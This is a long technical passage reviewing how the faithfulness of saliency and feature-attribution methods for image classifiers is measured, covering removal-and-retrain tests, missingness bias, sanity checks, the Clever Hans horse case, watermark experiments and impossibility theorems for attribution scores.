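Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is negative. The review contains the words "dull", "boring" and "overlong". Either "dull" or "boring" is enough to raise the probability from 0 to 0.6, having both adds nothing, and "overlong" adds 0.3. One explanation highlights "dull" and another highlights "overlong":

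| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "overlong" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Overlong" scores higher on comprehensiveness and "dull" scores higher on sufficiency, and both results are correct. The model can do without "dull" because "boring" is still in the text, but "dull" on its own supports the answer better than "overlong" does. DeYoung and colleagues presented the two measures as a starting point and said that the best way to measure faithfulness remained an open question.

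*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that such comparisons can be unfair when one method's scores cause the test to remove more information than another's. It proposes a correction for the expected information loss.

### Unfamiliar images and the retraining answer

The main objection to removal tests is that a blanked-out image is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall for that reason alone, even if the network did not rely on the removed pixels.

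Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, so the first network must have failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

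The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", used each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. Five new networks were then trained on the altered images. The further their accuracy fell, the better the method had found the informative pixels. For comparison, the test also ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

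Several popular methods did poorly. On all three photograph collections, and at every level of removal, erasing the pixels chosen by the gradient or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than erasing random pixels. SmoothGrad did no better than random selection. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

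ROAR tests a map on a retrained network, not the one the map was meant to explain, and this weakness matters for safety. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, and a faithful map marks the tag. ROAR erases the tag from every X-ray and trains a new network, which may learn to use the lungs instead. If the new network is about as accurate, the map gets a bad score even though it correctly reveals a shortcut the developer needs to know about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed. Partly for this reason, they test several levels of pixel removal. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network.

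Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem by blurring the maps before running the test. A blur uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some improvements were small. It also improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a later variant of the test. Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which processing the map improves its ROAR score but makes the map identical for every model, and so useless as an explanation.

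They trace the effect to the shape of the erased area. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so an image can lose many scattered pixels and still be recognisable, whereas one large hole removes whole parts of the object. They erased half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using any information about the network. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle.

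This also casts some doubt on the ranking in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the top-ranked methods, seemed to erase whole objects, while the other methods erased pixels spread more widely over the image. Part of the top two methods' advantage may therefore have come from the shape of the erased regions.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the distortion caused by blanked-out pixels "missingness bias". When they blacked out random patches covering half of each photograph, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembled.

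They then checked whether a removal test could still be used to identify a genuine explanation. They compared four LIME-style rankings of an image's patches: one for the network itself, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for a network of another design, and one random ranking. For ResNet-50, covering the top-ranked patches changed the network's answer about equally often with all four, so the test could not distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one.

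A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so it can run without some of them and needs no filler. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test this way, removing the patches highlighted by the network's own explanation changed its answers fastest, while removing those highlighted by a random explanation had little effect. Removal tests are therefore more credible for transformers than for convolutional networks, if the software actually drops the patches.

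Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show what happens if it blacks them out instead. Their transformer found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer on intact scans, p(c), and on masked ones, p′(c):

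bias = Σ p′(c) × log(p′(c)/p(c))

If a network classifies 50% of intact scans and 10% of masked ones as "tumour", the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the two rates were equal.

Their remedy adjusts the network's outputs z with a linear formula, Wz + b, and leaves the network itself unchanged. They choose W and b so that the adjusted answer for a masked scan matches the network's answer for the intact scan. Fitting this formula takes far less computation than retraining, and the formula often reduced the bias more, though retraining did better on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP maps of the adjusted network also scored better on sufficiency.

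The procedure's target is questionable, however, because it is the original answer even when the mask hides the tumour. A low bias therefore shows that the answers have the right frequencies, but not that the network responds properly to missing evidence. The maps also describe the adjusted network, so they help a hospital only if it uses that version.

### Artificial data with a known answer

Researchers who create their own data know which features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues used such data to check ROAR. They generated examples with 16 features, of which only the first four were informative:

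x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10, and the label is "yes" when z > 0

Here z is the signal, η is strong noise that all 16 features share, and ε is weak noise that differs from feature to feature. The lists a and d give the amounts of signal and shared noise in each feature, and a is zero for the last twelve features.

Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all twelve were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had been wrong.

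But the formula indicates that the known answer, though true of the data, was wrong about which features the model used. Suppose there are only two features, x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η. The second predicts nothing by itself, but a model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂ = z/10. If a tester replaces x₂ with its average, the noise in x₁ hides the signal and the model fails, because it depended on x₂. The linear model in the experiment could cancel the shared noise in the same way, and a least-squares fit gives weight to the twelve "uninformative" features in order to do this.

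This difficulty affects artificial data in general, because a model can be accurate without using the feature the data's designers had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, and it passed its test by using the shapes' positions. Scoring its heat maps by how well they traced the shapes would have meant judging them against a rule the network never learned.

One solution is to know how the model works as well as what the data contain, as in the earlier example of a network that responds to two hospital tags. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of unit tests for attribution methods, modeled on the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. The drawback is that the models must be simple. Tomsett and colleagues tried to obtain true maps with images based on tests of human visual reasoning, but they had to use very simple models, and the results gave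 little indication of what happened with more complex ones.

### Overlap with human outlines

The third approach compares the map with what a person would highlight. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's outline. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a study of classifiers for very large images, breaks ties at random, because a map with the same score everywhere would get a perfect 1.000 if any tied pixel counted. A stricter measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover.

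In 2022, researchers at Stanford University applied both measures to chest X-rays. They tested Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings on 668 test X-rays to provide the reference. Three others outlined the same findings so that the team could compare the maps with human performance.

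Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference, but on average its IoU was 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate. Its IoU was higher than theirs on two findings, consolidation (filled areas of lung) and atelectasis (collapsed areas). The radiologists' own outlines were also far from perfect matches, with a best average IoU for any finding of 0.720.

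The maps did worst on small or irregular findings, which may be partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. Suppose a tube 4 pixels wide runs down a column of cells 16 pixels wide. The best possible map on that grid highlights exactly those cells, but its IoU is only 4/16, or 0.25. This limit may help explain why the maps had an IoU of only 0.163 for support devices, a category that includes tubes, catheters and pacemakers, even though the network recognised them very well, with an AUC of 0.969.

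A low overlap can also have two causes, as the Stanford team explains. The network may use the right part of the X-ray while the map fails to show it, in which case a developer might reject a good network because of a bad map. Or the network may rely on a shortcut that the map shows faithfully. The overlap is also low if both are at fault, so the developer can't tell from the score which to repair. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly point out that if a network uses the road to recognise a car, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower.

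Overlap therefore measures how closely an explanation resembles a human's answer (plausibility) and how well it finds an object (localisation). Localisation is useful in itself to a radiologist who wants to know where to look. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a relative of Grad-CAM, treats overlap as a different kind of score from deletion and insertion and reports it separately.

### How far the measures agree

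Tomsett and colleagues made an early attempt to check whether faithfulness measures are themselves reliable. They used statistics from psychological testing to see how consistently two measures ranked four attribution methods and an edge filter, applied to a network for small photographs. The first measure, AOPC, averages the drop in the network's score as pixels are removed. The second removes single pixels and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting drop. The rankings could be unreliable from image to image, and the two measures did not capture the same notion of faithfulness. The unreliability across images is a particular problem for operators, because they depend on the map for a single image, and a method's average score gives little assurance that this map is faithful.

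Later evaluations have found the same mixture of agreement and conflict. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that methods rank differently under ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can score higher than leading methods on existing measures. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concludes that current measures rest on hidden assumptions and do not compare maps fairly.

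*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It applied 13 attribution methods and 17 measures to four models that read documents. Several faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly, and occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. Its ranking is not very surprising, since occlusion computes its map by removing parts of the input, much as the removal tests do. The team judged two measures unreliable, including infidelity.

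Infidelity uses a map's scores to predict how much the output will change when something is removed, and averages the squared errors. Which map does better can depend on what the tester removes. In the network with two hospital tags, Integrated Gradients gives each tag 0.5 and the gradient gives each 0. Removing one tag at a time doesn't change the output, so the squared error is 0 for the gradient and 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. Removing both tags together lowers the output by 1, so the squared error is 1 for the gradient and 0 for Integrated Gradients.

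*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports how closely a new measure, which turns an explanation into a predictor and tests it on new data, agrees with two others. Across 1,040 comparisons of four explanation methods, the new measure's rankings had an average correlation of 0.452 with those of faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of features, and 0.433 with those of infidelity. At that level of correlation, two measures tend to rank methods similarly but will often differ on which is best.

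Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this conflict isn't measurement error. They prove that any one of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in the opposite order to the other two. They also rewrite eight measures in a common form and find that these test three different claims: that the attribution scores predict changes in the output, that the output depends on the highlighted features, or that those features are enough to support the output. Requiring a heat map to be faithful doesn't specify which of these claims it makes. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, add a claim that existing measures mostly don't test: that a map explains why the model gave one answer and not another, such as "husky" and not "shih-tzu".

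Their argument accounts for the film review and the two tags, but not for every failure. Jain and colleagues found that a removal test can fail to distinguish a network's own explanation from a random one, in which case the test isn't working. A low correlation between two measures could have either cause, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several measures and where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues would also choose the measure to suit the use. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must accurately state the main reasons. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with, for instance, the average of applicants at or just above the passing score, which gives a reason to prefer one baseline input over another. Even then, an explanation may not be useful to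 its reader, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third measure all predicted usefulness poorly.

A developer who suspects that a network relies on hospital tags needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on them, meaning whether it would change if all of them were removed.

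## Why an unfaithful heat map can look right

An edge detector is a filter that marks where a picture's brightness changes sharply. It uses no neural network or training data, yet it turns a photograph of a bird into an outline of the bird. Adebayo and colleagues compared such outlines with heat maps from popular attribution methods and found some strikingly similar. Attribution methods also use the picture as input, so their maps can pick up its outlines regardless of what the network has learned. A reader who sees the bird outlined above the label "bird" is likely to take the outline as the reason for the label, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a risk of confirmation bias.

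### Scrambling the network

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests how much of a heat map comes from the network. One check replaces the learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same picture. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map stays the same, it can't be describing what the original network learned. The paper randomises layers individually and also cumulatively, from the output layer towards the input. The cumulative version takes 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier.

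The other check trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled, until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. That network can only guess on new images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method's maps stayed the same after the shuffle, they would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at every layer on the way back, which gives clean, sharp maps. It failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, though Grad-CAM's pass depends somewhat on the measure. On SSIM, a standard score for how similar two images are, Grad-CAM's results for Inception v3 clustered with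 those of the two methods that failed.

In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. But when the team kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

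An unfaithful heat map can look right because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. For example, five pixels from a picture of a white digit on a black background might have the values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying them by five random "gradients", say 3, −1, −2, 1 and 4, gives 0, 0, −1.8, 0.8 and 0. The digit stands out against an empty background whatever the random numbers are. The network affects only the signs and sizes of the values, and software that plots absolute values discards the signs.

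Even the plain gradient can highlight edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring neurons are switched on. That pattern is the same across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too, but both change at the edge of a wing.

### How a backward pass can redraw the picture

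*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image, regardless of the class being explained, when a small convolutional network has random weights and enough filters.

To see why in a toy case, suppose a patch of the image is (1, 0), a bright pixel next to a black one, and eight neurons receive it. Two neurons have the weights (1, 1), two have (1, −1), two have (−1, 1) and two have (−1, −1). In each pair, the class score adds one neuron's output and subtracts the other's. A neuron fires only if its weighted sum is positive, so the four with weights (1, 1) or (1, −1) fire.

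- The true gradient adds up the weights of those four neurons with their signs: (1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation discards the negative terms: (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the brightness.

If every +1 becomes −1 and vice versa, as when explaining the opposite class, guided backpropagation still gives (2, 0). In a larger random network, the terms of the true gradient don't cancel exactly, and its map looks like noise.

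The reconstruction works well because convolutional filters cover only small patches. Nie and colleagues estimate that bringing the error below 0.1 takes at most around a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. They found that Deconvolution, a related method from Zeiler and Fergus, behaves in much the same way if the network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area. The proof covers random weights, but they saw the same behaviour in a trained network, VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly with the class they asked about, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

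Some versions of LRP have a different fault with a similar result. The LRP formula given earlier allows negative contributions, but a common variant passes relevance only along positive ones. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that such a pass gradually forgets where it started. Imagine layers of two neurons, each of which hands 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts at (1, 0) and one of "dog" at (0, 1):

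| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two explanations are practically the same. Using VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues got nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture. They measured the same convergence for a popular setting of LRP that keeps some negative relevance. They note that other researchers had used the positive-only variant to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

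Of the methods they tested that change the rules of the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided this fault. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights. The LRP formula given earlier avoids the fault too, but in simple networks it is equivalent to gradient × input, so its heat map copies the picture because the gradient is multiplied by the input.

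*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a more favorable interpretation, that these maps represent the information from the image that went into the decision rather than a score for each pixel. Even if that is right, most readers don't read heat maps that way.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the pictures used in the test. Adebayo and colleagues had tested methods on handwritten digits and photographs with a single central object. A correct map of a digit classifier highlights the digit, and so might a map of a random network, because the picture contains nothing else.

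They therefore made images containing more than one object. In one experiment, they added rectangles or circles to digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's map. It also highlighted the correct half of paired photographs, such as the espresso in a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

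The researchers judged these example maps by eye, so the results show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not how reliably it does. They don't contradict the proof by Nie and colleagues, which concerns random weights. They matter for shortcuts because an X-ray with a hospital tag is more like the espresso and the baboon than like a lone digit.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the randomisation test measures heat maps. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but they did clearly better when the team blurred the highlighted regions and observed how the network's output changed.

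Noise can inflate a method's score when SSIM is used to test whether its maps change with the network's weights. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and two patches of random noise don't vary together. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an excellent score, because its maps would seem to change completely when the weights changed. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the network.

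The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. By the team's formula, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under new random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little.

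They conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about the lower layers doesn't explain the results for guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no learned layer remained.

A small change to a saliency method can also be enough for it to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the classes compete for each pixel and sets the irrelevant pixels to zero, which allowed gradient × input and LRP to pass. The paper calls for subtler tests.

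Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two revised versions of MPRT. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity score, randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes. This should keep noisy methods from gaining an unfair advantage, because a map that is already noise has little room to become more complex. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which develops the same two tests, identifies the order of the layers and the choice of similarity score as the original test's weak points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails a sanity check.

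### The horse photographs

The best-known success of heat maps involves LRP. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture with hand-made descriptors and feeds the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

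For one horse photograph, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. The team then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

When they then cut the tag out of the horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

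Reading maps one at a time is slow, so the team also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts a classifier's maps into groups with similar patterns. For horses it found four groups: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was using a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes, the plain blue padding that the software had added to the borders of pictures to make them square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions. People had looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut.

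The edits prove that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The heat map helped the team choose where to edit, but it could have done that just by highlighting anything conspicuous. The network's heat map is evidence against that possibility, because it did not highlight the same tag. The comparison isn't clean, however, since the team used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. People often retell the case as a discovery about neural networks, but the Fisher vector classifier is not a neural network.

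### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the horse result generalises. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and laid a watermark, a pale, translucent logo with text, over some of them. They made three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, half of each did, so it was uninformative. In the third, none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, repeating the training with five random splits of the data and five random starts.

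The accuracy figures (AUC) confirm that the first set taught the networks a shortcut:

| Watermarks in training | Tested with no watermarks | Tested with half of each class marked | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.863 | 0.790 | 0.923 |
| Half of each | 0.892 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| None | 0.898 | 0.871 | 0.847 |

The team then made a marked and an unmarked copy of every test picture and computed heat maps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients. For each map they calculated

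relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

using absolute values. A result of 1 means that the watermark's area is nothing special. Without the watermark, the area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. With it, the averages over cats and dogs were:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
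| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The watermark received roughly twice the average importance, somewhat less with Deconvolution, whether or not it was useful to the network. Its presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether it had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes.

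That conclusion needs some care, because a conspicuous feature can also affect the network. The clearest example is the networks trained without watermarks, whose AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of each class was marked, and to 0.847 when most of the marked animals were dogs. The second fall suggests that the unfamiliar logo pushed their answers towards "cat". A faithful map of these networks should highlight the logo, so their high scores are not evidence against the methods.

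The networks trained with half of each class marked are a much better test. Their AUC hardly changed, at 0.892, 0.886 and 0.887, so the watermark had little effect on their answers. Yet four of the five methods gave the watermark 1.7 times the average importance, the same as the edge detector did. The heat maps could still be faithful if the network used the watermark's pixels as a suppressor variable, to subtract the logo from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues report accuracy and importance but not how much the output changed when they added the logo to a given picture, which would have helped to settle this.

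The figure of 2% to 3% also makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and most of the variation comes from the watermark's presence. On the marked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply a share of roughly 10% for Integrated Gradients and 20% for LRP-αβ. The maps therefore contain some information about what the networks learned, which a statistician could extract from hundreds of them. But a developer looking at one map would have little chance of telling 2.0 from 1.7, and would have no second network to compare it with.

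Another experiment changed only how the pictures were stored, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the pale watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered, even for networks that relied on it. Integrated Gradients mostly did the same. These methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so a pale watermark stored as small numbers gets small scores. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

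Another experiment altered the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change mainly when brightness had been informative in training.

All five methods were already known to have a weakness, either multiplication by the input or a modified backward pass. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion, so their result doesn't extend to Grad-CAM, the method that clinical studies use most. They also tested only one standard type of network and used the default settings for each method.

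The horse finding still holds, because the edits established it independently of the map. But it no longer supports inferring from a highlighted tag that the model relies on it. A developer who makes that inference may reject or retrain a network that was safely ignoring a watermark. The reversed encoding suggests a worse mistake, in which the network relies on a mark but the map shows it as unimportant.

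### Training maps to match human attention

A map can also look right because somebody tuned the method to make it look right, as Smilkov and colleagues partly did with SmoothGrad. Some researchers now adjust the settings of attribution methods to match human annotations. Clark and colleagues warn that a method tuned to highlight lesions that experts have outlined may miss a feature the experts didn't know about, even if the network uses it.

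If people mark the regions that ought to count, developers can train the network itself to use them. An accurate map would then look plausible because the network uses the regions people expect. Researchers have tried this with networks that answer questions about pictures. Accuracy improved, but a later study found that random annotations worked as well as human ones, so the networks had apparently not learned where people look.

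Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, designed a training procedure to fix this. It minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the error on the full picture
- the error when only the regions people marked as important are visible
- confidence when only the unimportant regions are visible
- the mismatch between the model's importance scores and the human ones
- the importance that the model's explanation gives to unimportant regions

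The combination raised accuracy, by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods on one set of unfamiliar test questions. Random annotations did not produce the same gain. The combination may have worked because three of the five terms act on the network's answers. A network trained only to produce a matching map could learn to do so without changing how it answers.

Ying and colleagues also found that plausible explanations went with correct answers only when the explanations were faithful. An explanation that matched the human highlights but did not reflect the model's reasoning was no sign of a correct answer. This is a correlation across individual questions, but it undermines the habit of treating a human-looking map as a sign of quality by itself. The team also tested several scores for "right reasons", such as whether the answer stayed the same when unimportant regions changed. These scores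 predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data no better than ordinary test accuracy did.

Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection to persuasive explanations applies to any developer who optimises for plausibility, because a map tuned to convince people will also make the model's errors look justified. VISFIS avoids part of this objection because it is meant to improve the model's reasoning as well as its explanation, but the objection applies in full to tuning the map alone. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had adjusted their maps until the highlights fell on horses, they would have had no reason to look in the bottom left corner.

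## What attribution scores cannot reveal in principle

Some attribution methods mislead because of how they compute scores, as guided backpropagation does when it reconstructs the input image. Other limits remain even when the scores are computed exactly, because readers want to infer things that the scores don't determine.

### One score, many possible models

A developer who sees a score for a hospital tag usually wants to know how the output would respond if the tag changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better at this than random guessing. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

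When a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). Suppose x is the brightness of a tag, the X-ray has x = 1, and the baseline input is 0:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of a slightly brighter tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: f = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B: f = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| C: f = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
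| D: f = 1 − x up to x = 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C get the same score but respond in three different ways. A and D get different scores, although they are identical for every x above 0.5. The plain gradient is 1, 0, −1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, which is the correct answer in each case.

Model D also shows that a score of zero doesn't mean the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

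The proof extends the example to models with many features:

1. Pick two behaviours that the developer wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling as feature j increases.
2. For each behaviour, build a model that depends only on feature j and behaves that way within a distance δ of x.
3. By linearity, feature j's score is the same as in a one-feature model. By completeness, that score is f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
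4. Bend each model outside the interval until both have the same score for feature j. Every other feature scores 0.

Any rule for reading the scores must now treat the two models alike. If it calls the rising model "rising" with probability 0.8, it also calls the falling model "rising" with probability 0.8. In general,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the probability that it rules out a behaviour that is absent. Each is the value for the model on which the rule does worst by that measure. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.5, which sum to 1.

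The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the interval, as an all-black image usually does. Second, the family of possible models must include the bent ones. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. Linear models do not meet it, and most attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly.

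The theorem also concerns changes near x, not the change from x to the baseline. With one feature, the score is exactly the effect of changing that feature to its baseline value. With several features, the score can differ from that effect, as the example of the two hospital tags showed.

Training may never produce these worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over models. For some simple polynomials and suitable baselines, they found that the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8. If a follows a standard normal distribution, that happens 31% of the time.

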